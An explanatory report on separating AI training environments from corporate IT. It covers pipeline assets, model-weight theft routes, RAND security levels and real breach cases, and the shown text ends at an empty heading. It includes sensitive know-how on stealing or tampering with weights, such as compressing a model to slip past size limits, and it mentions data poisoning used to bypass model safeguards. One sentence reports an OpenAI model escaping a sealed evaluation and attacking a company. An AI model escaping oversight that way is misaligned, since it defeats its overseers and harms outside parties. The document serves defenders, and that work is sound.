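# Separating AI development environments from corporate IT and auditing the AI pipeline for security weaknesses

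## The AI pipeline, corporate IT and what it means to separate them

An AI development environment consists of the computers, accounts, storage and networks that an organisation uses to prepare data and to train, test and store AI models. Corporate IT consists of the systems all staff use for ordinary work, such as email, chat, office laptops and shared files. The two often overlap because AI teams tend to start out on the organisation's existing network and login system. Separating them means deciding which people, programs and data may pass between them and blocking the rest. This protects the AI pipeline, the sequence of steps and tools that turns raw data and code into a trained model ready for use.

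### The pipeline, step by step

Commercial laboratories publish little about how their pipelines run, but the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre have published a good deal about Apertus, a family of language models. The largest has 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

The AI pipeline starts with data collection. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the Apertus data came from established archives or by direct transfer. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues also noticed large-scale web crawling from inside the centre, partly to check which site owners had opted out. The traffic looked so much like an attack that internet providers raised alerts. If anyone had blocked the centre's addresses, unrelated scientific work would also have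 lost access to outside services, because the AI work shared those addresses with everything else.

Preparation turns the raw material into something a model can train on. Staff filter out personal details and unusable text, and a program splits the rest into tokens, which are numbered fragments of words. The tokenised Apertus data took up about 63 TB in roughly 2,800 large files.

In training, a program feeds the tokens through the model in batches and adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch. The resulting numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. The main Apertus run took roughly three months and more than 6 million graphics processor (GPU) hours. Every 250 steps, the training program saved a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, so that the team would not lose the whole run in a crash. The software ran in containers, packaged bundles that the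 team built on images from the chipmaker Nvidia, so a good deal of outside code reached the training machines.

Shorter rounds of training follow the long one. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes training on example answers, then on problems whose solutions a program can check, then on pairs of better and worse replies. The team released the 70-billion-parameter weights at four points in this process. A company that keeps its models secret would have to guard all four sets of weights, though its managers might think of only one. People outside the core team may also handle the data at this stage. For the first Apertus release, volunteers labelled a sample of the training examples through a web application on the supercomputing platform, so the team did not have to copy the datasets elsewhere.

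Evaluation means running the model against test questions and having people try to get harmful answers out of it. The results show where a model fails and what dangerous help it can give, which is why the NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, a 2023 multinational document, include them among the assets to protect. The finished weights then go into storage and on to the systems that serve users. This hand-over complicates security because the serving systems need a copy of the weights and usually have to answer requests from the internet at all hours.

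### What an intruder could take, change or destroy

The Apertus developers give away their weights, data and code, so theft would do them little harm, but tampering or destruction would still harm them. Most organisations have to worry about all three, and the damage depends on the asset.

| Asset | If someone steals it | If someone tampers with it | If it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Private or licensed material gets out; a rival saves the work of collection | The model learns what the intruder wants | Collection and cleaning start again |
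| Code and configuration | Methods and weak points become known | The intruder's instructions run on the training machines | Runs stop, and nobody can reproduce earlier results |
| Weights and checkpoints | The thief has a working model | Users receive an altered model | Months of computing go to waste |
| Credentials (passwords, keys, access tokens) | The thief can do whatever the account can do | The intruder gains lasting access or locks out staff | People and automated jobs cannot log in |
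| Research know-how | A rival builds better models of its own | Researchers follow false results | Staff repeat old experiments |

Weights stand out because using them takes far fewer resources than making them. The research organisation RAND (2024) points out in *Securing AI Model Weights* that they are the end product of the data, computing power and research behind a model. A rival would need all three to rebuild the model, but a thief can run a stolen copy with only enough computing power and the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights.

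Checkpoints guard mainly against accidental loss. If they are kept in the same storage as the running job, under the same accounts, an intruder who can delete one checkpoint can delete them all.

Tampering with data is harder to notice than deleting it. Models learn their decision rules from data, so an attacker who can manipulate the data can manipulate the model. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, opens its advice with this point. *AI Integrity*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, argues that this danger gets too little attention compared with theft. It gives the example of a security researcher who, in 2025, placed malicious text in public code repositories that were used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, giving users a way past its safeguards. By this account, he never had to enter the developer's network. A boundary around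 the training machines would not have stopped him unless someone also checked the incoming data.

Organisations most easily lose track of the credentials for machine accounts, which are used by programs rather than people. For example, a job that copies data every night needs a key to log in, and that key is often stored in a script or settings file. Anyone who can read the file can take the key and use it to get the same access as the job.

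Of the assets in the AI pipeline, research know-how is the one a technical boundary protects least well. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the techniques and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems, and finds it spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Stolen weights are useful immediately, while using a stolen training method takes chips, data and engineers, but someone who has these can apply the method to every later model as well. Much of this knowledge sits in corporate IT, in chat threads and slide decks, and some of it can leak in a short conversation. The paper therefore puts most emphasis on compartmentalisation, dividing the knowledge so that fewer people and machines hold all of it.

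### The example company and its 140 GB

Take an invented company, "the example company" from here on. It has 600 staff, 30 of whom train models, and 400 machine accounts. It holds 200 TB of training data and one model of 70 billion parameters. The size of the model follows from the number format. Most developers run language models in BF16, a 16-bit format that *ZipServ* (2026), a paper on compressing models, describes as the de facto standard for the purpose. Sixteen bits are two bytes, so:

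70,000,000,000 parameters × 2 bytes = 140,000,000,000 bytes = 140 GB

The training data is about 1,400 times larger. The company's most valuable file would fit on an ordinary portable drive.

The same weights take up more space in a full training checkpoint, which holds three numbers for each parameter: the weight at higher precision and two running averages that the training program needs to resume. Each number takes four bytes, which makes 12 bytes per parameter, or 840 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The training system in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) keeps the same three numbers. A thief doesn't need the running averages and can round the weights to lower precision, which reduces the total to 140 GB.

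*Retrieval Augmented Biomedical Question Answering with Weak Question Recovery and Neural Reranking* (2026) describes a 70-billion-parameter model compressed to four bits per parameter so that it runs on a single 40 GB graphics card. The weights then take 35 GB, plus about 1.1 GB of scaling factors. The RAND report assumes that leading models take up terabytes and that their size makes theft easier to notice. Compression weakens this protection, because an intruder who can run programs inside the example company's environment could compress the model there and copy out about 36 GB, with some loss of accuracy.

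### Where corporate IT and AI work meet

Corporate IT includes email, chat, laptops, shared folders, and the finance and personnel systems. It also includes a directory, the central list of accounts that other systems use to check each login. AI work often relies on the same infrastructure. NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), written for organisations that run models developed by others, notes that these organisations typically put AI systems inside their existing IT infrastructure.

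The example company has the usual ties between corporate IT and the AI pipeline. All 600 staff use one login system, so a researcher's email password, or a session opened with it, may also give access to the training cluster. The 30 people who train models read email and browse the web on the same laptops they use to control training runs. The administrators who reset passwords and install updates for the sales team have the same powers over the training machines. Researchers put datasets, scripts and sometimes checkpoints in shared folders because that is the quickest way to pass them to a colleague. Each of these arrangements saves money or time but also lets a security problem in corporate IT spread to the pipeline.

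Separating the AI pipeline from corporate IT should not split accountability for security. NSA advises that the person accountable for the organisation's security in general also be accountable for the security of its AI systems. If a different manager is responsible for each side, both may assume that the other is monitoring the connections between them.

Intruders exploit these ties through lateral movement, which means moving from the first system they enter to others connected to it. Suppose a clerk in the accounts department opens a malicious attachment. The intruder now controls one unimportant laptop and searches it for saved passwords, login tokens and lists of other machines. The clerk's account can read a company-wide shared folder, where a researcher once left a script containing a machine account's key. That key opens the storage that holds the training data. After the first email,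 the intruder didn't have to break any software and used only valid logins, so the movement is hard to tell from ordinary work. Real breaches have followed the same pattern.

### Three degrees of separation

Separate accounts and permissions are the lightest form of separation. Everyone stays on the same network, but the 30 people who train models get a second account for that work, and only those accounts can open the model storage. This shuts out the other 570 staff and anyone who steals their passwords. It does not stop an intruder who controls the directory and can grant permissions. Office laptops can also still reach the storage over the network, so a flaw in the storage software could let in someone without permission.

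Separate networks close that path. The training machines and their storage sit on their own network, and a firewall, which filters traffic by rules, admits only the connections on a short list. An office laptop outside the list cannot even try a password. The two networks may still run over the same physical equipment, with software keeping them separate. Coles and colleagues describe a Swiss supercomputer that hosts several logically isolated platforms, where operators can move a computer from one platform to another by relabelling and reconfiguring it. That let them lend extra machines to the Apertus training run when deadlines were close. It also implies that anyone who took over the management software could change the boundaries between platforms. Some resources were still shared, and unrelated jobs on a shared file system slowed the early training runs.

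Physically separate systems share no computers, storage or network equipment with corporate IT, so attackers cannot cross between the two through a flaw in a common switch or common management software. This requires duplicate hardware and, for many staff, a second computer. Physical separation can still include one guarded connection to the outside. An environment with no network connection has an air gap, and data enters or leaves it only on media that people carry. TechTarget's *air gapping*, a reference entry, also includes "logical air gaps", meaning separation by software. Under the stricter definition used here, a system with any network connection has no air gap, even if its supplier says it does.

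The stronger forms of separation depend on the weaker ones. If the example company bought a new cluster and put it in a locked room, but let it check passwords against the corporate directory over one permitted connection, an intruder who controlled the directory could still log in to the cluster.

### Encryption, audits and their limits

Separation does not protect data on a disk that has been taken out of the building. Encryption does, by scrambling the data so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. A common method, AES-256, uses a 256-bit (32-byte) key, which has too many possible values for anyone to find by trial and error. The security of 140 GB of weights then depends partly on keeping those 32 bytes secret, and encryption is worth little if the key is stored in a file beside the data. NSA therefore recommends keeping keys in a hardware security module,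 a device built to hold keys and resist attempts to extract them. Organisations can encrypt data at rest (on disks), in transit (on networks) and, with special hardware, during processing. Protecting data during processing is the hardest, because a training program ordinarily needs readable numbers to calculate with, and an intruder who has taken over that program's account can read them too. Encryption does not prove where data came from, so organisations also compute a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and add a digital signature, which ties the fingerprint to whoever holds the signing key.

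In an audit, someone periodically compares the protections in place with a written standard and asks for evidence. Monitoring runs continuously and looks for events. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break in. At the example company, an auditor might take the list of 400 machine accounts and ask who owns each one, what it can open and when someone last changed its key. A monitoring system might raise an alarm when one of those accounts reads the entire weights file at three in the morning. A penetration tester might be given an ordinary office laptop and a week to reach the weights. Each method can miss different problems. An auditor can confirm that every rule is in force without noticing that the rules omit something. Monitoring misses whatever nobody thought to log. A failed penetration test shows only that the testers did not get in by the routes they tried in the time they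 had, and a successful one may reveal a single open route and leave others unexamined.

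## Why AI development should be separated from corporate IT

An organisation should assume that intruders will sometimes take over an office computer. Staff open attachments from strangers, visit websites and install software, and among hundreds of people someone will eventually make a mistake or face an attack that nobody could have spotted. Each office computer that can connect to the weights and training data is then a route for lateral movement. Separation removes most of these routes, leaving few enough for a security team to watch each one closely.

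### How likely a break-in is

Suppose each of the example company's 600 laptops has a 1% chance of falling to an intruder in a given year, and that the chances are independent. The 1% is only an assumption for the sake of the sum. The chance that at least one laptop falls is:

1 − 0.99^600 ≈ 0.998, or 99.8%

For the laptops of the 30 people who train models, the same calculation gives a 26% chance of at least one break-in a year. Even if the risk per laptop were one in a thousand, the chance across 600 laptops would be 45%. These risks are not independent, because one malicious email may reach the whole company. Break-ins would therefore tend to cluster, with quieter years in between.

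The 26% is probably too low, because anyone who wants the weights will target the people who can open them. If that raises the risk to 5% per laptop, the chance of at least one break-in among the 30 is 79%. Having fewer laptops to defend is therefore not enough, and the company also has to make it hard for an attacker to get from a researcher's laptop to the weights.

Organisations that take security seriously still suffer break-ins, and RAND gives several older examples. In Operation Aurora, attackers used deceptive emails to get at the trade secrets of Google and other leading US companies. Attackers breached LastPass, which makes a password manager, through an employee's personal computer, using a flaw in media software that the vendor had fixed more than two years earlier. Others put spyware on the iPhones of staff at Kaspersky, a security company. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich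 and colleagues thought even an amateur with a few days and $1,000 could exploit exposed passwords, trick staff or tamper with third-party software.

### Before and after at the example company

Before separation, the company's laptops, training machines and storage share one network. Only 30 people need the weights, but any of the 600 laptops can connect to the storage server. An intruder who steals the key to any of the 400 machine accounts can also connect to it.

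The company then moves the training machines and the weights to a separate network with its own login system. People enter through one gateway, a computer that checks each user and records what passes through it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Laptops that can connect to the weights storage | 600 | 30, all through the gateway |
| People whose stolen login gives an intruder a start | 600 | 30 |
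| Machine accounts that can connect | 400 | Only those that run pipeline jobs |
| Administrators with power over the storage | Everyone who manages office IT | A separate, smaller group |
| What the security team has to watch | Every laptop, account and shared folder | The gateway and a short list of automated transfers |

Separation cuts the number of laptops with a route to the weights by 95%, but the improvement in monitoring may matter more. On the shared network, a connection from an accounts laptop to the storage server is easy to miss among all the other laptop traffic. After separation, that laptop has no legitimate reason to contact the server, so the firewall blocks any attempt and the security team can treat it as a warning. The team can also learn the normal working habits of the 30 people who use the gateway, which it could hardly do for 600.

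These protections depend on the company keeping no copies of the weights elsewhere. RAND treats gathering every copy onto a few controlled and monitored systems as a precondition for many other protections, because a thief who finds a less secure copy can bypass them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a rule against keeping weights on laptops removes whole categories of attack. At the example company, a researcher who saved one checkpoint to a shared folder would undo most of the improvement in the table.

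The gateway also becomes the obvious target, and a flaw in it could expose everything behind it. But the company can patch one gateway within hours, remove any software it doesn't need and pay testers to attack it. The company could not do the same for 600 laptops that have to run whatever the sales and finance departments use.

### Thefts that went through office systems

In early 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where staff discussed their latest work. The intruder did not get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its models, according to two unnamed people quoted in The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report. Executives told staff that April but not the public or law enforcement. They believed the intruder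 was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

The report doesn't explain why the intruder got no further. Separation may have stopped the intruder, or the intruder may never have tried to get past it. The stolen know-how was in a chat system, outside any boundary around the training machines. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a manager at OpenAI, afterwards warned the board that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI has said it disagrees with many of his later claims about its work.

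Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to develop software for its supercomputing data centres and gave him access to confidential designs. In *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*, a March 2024 press release, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that from May 2022 Ding copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Google's data loss prevention system, software that looks for confidential material leaving the company, missed these uploads.

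TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* reports that Google also identified every device on its network, required a second proof of identity at login, logged file transfers and restricted the sensitive material to a subset of employees. It is unclear how small that subset was, since Ding's lawyers argued at trial that a wide range of employees and contractors could open many of the documents, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026).

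The uploads went on for about a year. A Google investigator questioned Ding only in December 2023, after he had uploaded more files to another personal account. Ding signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and resigned later that month. Google then learned that he had presented his own company at a start-up programme in China, and locked his laptop remotely. In January 2024 the FBI searched his home and found the files in an online account, a day before his booked flight to Beijing.

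Two years later, in January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. He had taken more than 2,000 pages covering Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended at the time that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September Ding received a sentence of one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release, as NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google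 engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Ding's method relied on a laptop that could both open confidential designs and upload files to the internet. It would have failed if staff could read those designs only inside a separate environment from which they could not paste or upload anything. He could still have photographed the screen, but capturing 2,000 pages that way would have taken much longer.

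In the most recent of these cases, the attackers used software that developers routinely install. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), published on 13 May, reports that malware in a common open-source library affected two employee devices in the corporate environment. The attackers used these devices to access some of the internal code repositories that the two employees could open, and stole a limited number of credentials. The repositories also held signing certificates, which computers use to verify that an app comes from OpenAI, so the company had to replace the certificates and told all users of its Mac apps to update by 12 June. It found no evidence that the attackers had used the stolen credentials or reached user data, production systems or intellectual property.

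OpenAI isolated the devices, ended the affected login sessions, changed every credential in those repositories and temporarily restricted the release of new code. The two employees' limited access probably helped too. The company's account does not mention a barrier between the corporate environment and the training systems, so it isn't evidence that one worked. OpenAI also wrote the account itself, soon after the incident.

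This incident is better evidence that some office machines will always be vulnerable. After an earlier incident, OpenAI had sped up its rollout of settings that would have blocked this download, but the phased rollout had not yet reached these two devices. On any given day, a company with hundreds of laptops will have a few without the latest protections. Separating AI development from corporate IT limits the damage if one of them is compromised before it is updated.

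### Trouble that starts in AI work

Separation also protects the rest of the organisation from its AI teams, who move large amounts of data, publish some of it and run a lot of outside code. In a case that came to light in 2023, Microsoft researchers had published image-recognition models on the code-sharing site GitHub, with a link to download the files from the company's cloud storage. The link contained an access token, a string that works like a key, which gave access to the entire storage account.

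Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* describes a link, found by the security company, that exposed 38 TB of private data alongside AI models. The data included backups of two employees' workstations, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal chat messages from 359 staff. The link also let visitors change and delete files, so an attacker could have planted malicious code in the models, which other researchers would have downloaded from a source they trusted.

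The token had been on GitHub since July 2020, and in October 2021 its expiry date was extended to 2051. Wiz reported it on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft disabled it two days later. Microsoft (2023) maintains that the link exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. It also admits that its scanner had detected the link earlier, but that the alert was marked as a false alarm.

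Anyone with the link could access this data without bypassing any security. The exposure was so large because private workstation backups were in the same storage account as files meant for the public. Wiz recommends a dedicated account for anything an organisation shares externally. With one, the same mistake would have exposed only the published models, though outsiders could still have tampered with them. Wiz sells cloud security tools, but following this advice costs very little.

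Security testers have found weaknesses in machine-learning platforms, the software that companies use to build, train and run models. In *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, Hawkins and Thompson of IBM's red team, which attacks systems with their owners' permission, write that organisations have often overlooked security in the rush to use AI. According to the survey *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), the team found that an attacker with a valid login to several widely used platforms could steal models, tamper with training data and exploit connected company data stores. IBM's *Becoming the trainer* adds that components such as notebooks, in which researchers write and run code, hold powerful permissions that can help an intruder reach other systems. *Hidden AI Security Threats in Machine Learning Platforms*, from the security firm Praetorian, describes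 self-service platforms whose designers often put ease of use ahead of isolation.

These firms sell security services, and their tests show what an intruder could do, not how often it happens. The tests are still a reason to limit connections between AI development systems and corporate IT. If the example company links its training platform to the customer database because a researcher might need it one day, anyone who takes over a researcher's login gets a route to the customer records. The intruder may also be the model under test. SANS's *SEC536* describes how an OpenAI model escaped from a sealed evaluation in July 2026 and attacked a real company.

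### If the network should confer no trust, why build a boundary?

Supporters of "zero trust" designs argue that a computer shouldn't be trusted because of its place on the network. They want the system to check who is making each request, from which device and with what permission. They distrust boundaries because machines behind a firewall tend to accept requests from each other without much checking, so an intruder who gets past the firewall can go almost anywhere. On this view, the example company should properly check every request to the weights storage, and then it wouldn't matter which network the request came from.

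Zero trust is the right approach inside the boundary. If the company's new environment trusted everyone who had come through the gateway, an intruder with one researcher's stolen session could move through it freely. But zero trust depends on the checks working, and RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes attacks that undermine the access control system and attacks that bypass it. RAND also notes that OpenSSL, a leading encryption program, had 21 reported high-severity flaws in nine years. If the example company's storage server had a flaw like that, separate networks would still keep 570 of the 600 laptops from reaching it.

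RAND recommends both zero trust and isolation. It defines five levels of protection for model weights, SL1 to SL5, each aimed at a stronger class of attacker. The first four levels require progressively more mature zero trust, measured on a scale from the US cybersecurity agency CISA. RAND adds dedicated devices for the weights at SL3, isolated storage at SL4 and a completely isolated network at SL5. It also recommends two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because the strongest attackers may know of flaws that the defenders don't.

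This order suggests that a company with little money should fix its logins and permissions before it buys a second network. The TanStack case suggests the same, since the attackers got into repositories that the two employees were allowed to open.

### Insiders and the cost to research

Separating AI development from corporate IT does not keep out authorised users, and Ding would presumably have been one. It helps against insiders mainly by reducing the number of people with access and limiting what each of them can do. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for an organisation at SL2, because the measures at that level don't address them. From SL3, it recommends giving fewer people access and using software that lets staff use a model while making the weights harder to copy.

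Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. The example company's 30 is already close to that range, but few of the 30 need to read the weights file itself. Most could use programs to start training jobs and test the model without getting access to the file. Restricting access to the weights doesn't stop know-how from leaking in conversation, and the experts in the study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worried most about leaks through people.

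Separation also slows research. People wait for someone to approve new software, can't paste an error message into a web search and may have to use a second computer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define their own five levels of protection for know-how. They expect little extra burden at the lowest two levels and noticeable constraints from the third up, and they think the top two would probably change how the whole organisation works. The experts they consulted largely agreed that strong measures were necessary and expensive, but disagreed about whether the benefit justified the expense in a particular organisation.

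Separation at least lets a company choose whose work the restrictions slow down. Suppose they take 20 minutes a day from each of the example company's 30 researchers. That comes to ten hours a day, or a little more than one full-time job. If the company kept everything on one network and imposed the same restrictions on all 600 staff, it would lose 200 hours a day, the equivalent of 25 full-time jobs. With separation, the other 570 can work much as before.

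Researchers may tolerate a 20-minute delay at the gateway, but probably not one of two days. A researcher who has a deadline and can't get a file through will be tempted to use a shared folder, which would leave an unprotected copy despite the money spent on separation. The company should therefore treat long gateway delays as a security problem and make routine transfers quick.

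## Deciding what to separate and how strongly

To decide how strongly to separate each part of its AI pipeline, an organisation can list its assets, identify likely attackers, choose a level of protection for each asset, and check the choice against laws and contracts. RAND's security levels can help it choose protection for model weights, and universities have developed tiers for sensitive data.

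### Listing the assets and their copies

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires developers to keep an inventory of their assets, including how they connect to and depend on each other. The inventory should have one line for each copy of a model, because a thief needs only the worst-protected copy. RAND names five settings in which a model may need protection: training, research, internal use, the public service and customers' own premises. The example company has a single model but might find copies of it in the training storage, a backup, the test machines and the servers that answer users.

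For each line, the company records who needs access and what would happen if someone stole, altered or deleted the copy. It has to consider alteration and deletion separately because RAND's levels deal only with theft. For example, someone who alters the copy of a public dataset can spoil the model, even though the data is worth nothing to a thief.

### Sizing up the attackers

RAND sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the definitions:

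| Class | People and time | Budget for one operation | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skills, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicate, industrial spies; also insiders |
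| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

Insiders have far less money than a syndicate, but RAND puts them in OC3 because defending against them takes a similar investment.

A state might mount a $10 million operation to steal a model worth $1 million. States build their tools once and use them many times, so an extra target costs them much less than $10 million. The most capable countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. The example company is an unlikely target for OC5, but it can't rule out OC4 if it works on something a foreign government wants.

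### The 38 routes to the weights

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. Most have already worked against real organisations.

| Category | Attack vectors |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Flaws with a patch that nobody installed; reported flaws without a full patch; newly discovered flaws; a ready supply of undisclosed flaws |
| Stealing logins (4) | Deceiving staff; cracking passwords; using exposed credentials; extending access already gained |
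| Undermining access control (4) | Weak encryption or login checks; deliberate backdoors; coding errors; stolen secrets on which the system relies |
| Bypassing access control (3) | Wrong settings; less secure copies; less secure ways of logging in |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | Flaws in machine-learning software; sabotaged machine-learning components; prompts that make a system run code; working out weights from a model's answers; training an imitation on those answers |
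| Unusual access to data or networks (3) | Crossing an air gap; picking up signals that equipment gives off; wiretaps |
| Physical access (7) | Reaching the machines; planting small devices; tampering with equipment elsewhere; evading locks and guards; opening protected hardware; armed break-in; military takeover |
| Supply chain (3) | Services and equipment; outside code; suppliers with access to information |
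| Human intelligence (5) | Bribery or persuasion; extortion; getting an agent hired; pressure on the organisation; access that its leaders approve |

Experts scored how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), generally assuming the victim was an average technology company. RAND then assigned the defence against each route to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1. Eight routes are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that has worried only about criminals may have no defence against those routes.

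The scores are rough averages of opinion. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and about weaker attackers. They differed widely over physical attacks, spies and leaked signals, and agreed that the AI-specific attacks were very uncertain. Known cases understate what states can do, since many of their operations never become public.

### What each level requires of networks and copies

The security levels match the attacker classes, so a system at SL3 should stop most OC3 attacks. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

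| Level | Network | Copies of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Commercial firewall and security software | Mainly in a cloud provider's data centre, encrypted where possible, with a log of who opens them |
| SL2 | Access only from the internal network or an encrypted connection to it; guests on a separate network | On servers, never on laptops; staff may make copies, but the company must prevent or search for any that break the rules |
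| SL3 | Machines used for nothing less secure; any cloud network reserved for sensitive data | In a few centrally managed places; staff cannot add copies or read the file directly |
| SL4 | Storage physically separate from the outside world, with a few defined connections | Only inside these protected set-ups, with hardware limits on how much data can leave |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network, or special hardware that cannot release the weights | Only inside that isolation |

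The biggest change for researchers comes at SL3. RAND offers three ways for them to work without reading the weights file. They can use a small set of functions that the security team has checked, run any code on a machine that limits its total output, or work freely in a room with no outside connections, from which nobody can carry a storage device. RAND would let at most 100 people use the output-limited machines, 50 enter the isolated room and 20 copy the weights. Each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.

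The example company can't simply adopt RAND's suggested output limits, because they are based on much larger models. One limit, for a model of 1 TB or more, allows each approved researcher 1 GB of output a month, or 30 GB in total for 30 researchers. The company's compressed weights are about 36 GB, so an intruder who controlled all 30 accounts could take them in 36 days. Even under the SL5 ceiling of 50 GB a month for an isolated network, the whole compressed model could be taken within a month.

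RAND also suggests keeping the total below 1% of the weights' size per year, and this rule does adapt to a smaller model:

36 GB × 1% = 0.36 GB a year, or about 1 MB a day for the whole team

That is enough for text and summary figures but little else. RAND advises an even lower limit, because a thief may be able to use part of a model and compression may improve. It also warns that output limits may stop working if small models become dangerous enough to need this protection. Some of the experts thought such limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

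### Where the leading laboratories stand

Public estimates of how secure AI laboratories are today are vague. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5, which would need new hardware and probably help from national security agencies. Many of its experts believed organisations had already adopted many of the recommended measures, especially at the lower levels. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the basic measures for protecting know-how. Neither report rates any laboratory by name.

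A laboratory can also have many of the measures for a level without having reached it. One with excellent encryption still fails SL2 if it has forgotten a copy of the weights on an ordinary server. Even a complete set of measures might not be enough for SL4 or SL5, because the experts disagreed about what those levels require. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder OC5. A laboratory that claims a level should therefore be ready to show evidence for each measure and the results of attempts to break in.

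### Why know-how needs its own levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scheme to research know-how in 2026, with 44 attack vectors and five "insight security levels", ISL1 to ISL5. Six of the vectors are new:

- getting people to reveal things in conversation
- risks from former employees
- surveillance from outside the premises
- surveillance from inside the premises
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
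- poisoning training data so that a model later gives secrets away

The output limit worked out above can keep weights inside the environment, but it can't contain know-how. At 1 MB a day, the compressed weights would take about 100 years to leave, while a 3 KB page describing a new training method would take under five minutes. The researcher who wrote the page could also carry it out from memory. Participants in the study's workshop said that even the attention mechanism, the idea behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

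Staff also need access to know-how in more places than they need access to the weights, because an engineer can't improve a training method without understanding it. A company that protects only its code leaves the same ideas exposed elsewhere.

The know-how levels therefore concentrate on dividing information between people:

| Level | Main additions for know-how |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Private test systems; software that detects intrusions on important devices |
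| ISL2 | Sensitive research shared only with teams that need it; proper procedures when staff leave |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments and sensitivity labels; divided networks; no personal devices or removable storage for AI research |
| ISL4 | Compartments separated by encryption; some networks with an air gap; restrictions on travel and remote work |
| ISL5 | No one works in more than one of the top compartments; no remote work on protected ideas; possibly living quarters on site |

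These measures supplement suitable protection for the weights, which is still needed because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. The two levels need not match, so an organisation could choose SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its know-how if it thought the weights were the more likely target. The level for know-how also depends on how long an idea will stay valuable, since strict compartments are not worth the effort for a technique that competitors will find within weeks.

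Even ISL1 and ISL2 are worth having, because some attacks depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. The study's experts thought amateurs could carry out these attacks, which include exploiting misconfigured systems or former employees.

### Tiers for sensitive data

Most organisations that adapt AI models worry more about exposing customer or patient data than about a foreign government stealing their model weights. Universities and health services often handle such data in a trusted research environment, also called a data safe haven. Researchers log in to analyse the data there and can take out only results that someone has checked.

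The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published a five-tier model in 2019. Each project gets its own environment, at a tier that depends on how much harm disclosure could do and who might want the data. The data owner and the lead researcher have to agree on the tier, and an independent referee joins them for more sensitive projects.

| Tier | Data | Typical environment |
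|---|---|---|
| 0 | Public data with nothing sensitive in it | Ordinary computers with internet access |
| 1 | Data that would do little harm if it got out, such as results awaiting publication | Much the same, with access limited to the project |
| 2 | Data with names replaced by codes, or artificial data, where the owner is confident that nobody can identify individuals | Remote access to an environment without internet; software from a package mirror, an internal server that stores outside software |
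| 3 | Personal data, coded data that someone might trace back to individuals, or sensitive business data | As tier 2, but with approved software only, and access only from managed devices in controlled places |
| 4 | Data whose disclosure could endanger people, or that a state might try to steal | As tier 3, with the strictest physical security |

The biggest change for researchers is from tier 1 to tier 2, where they lose internet access. Putting everything in tier 3 to be safe slows much of an organisation's work for no benefit, but personal data in tier 1 has almost no technical protection against a careless upload.

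SATRE, the Standard Architecture for Trusted Research Environments, is a British specification from 2023. It lists what such an environment should have, from governance and staff training to computing and data management, and marks each item as mandatory, recommended or optional. An organisation can use the Turing tiers to classify a dataset, then use SATRE to look for gaps in the environment it has built.

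### What laws and standards require

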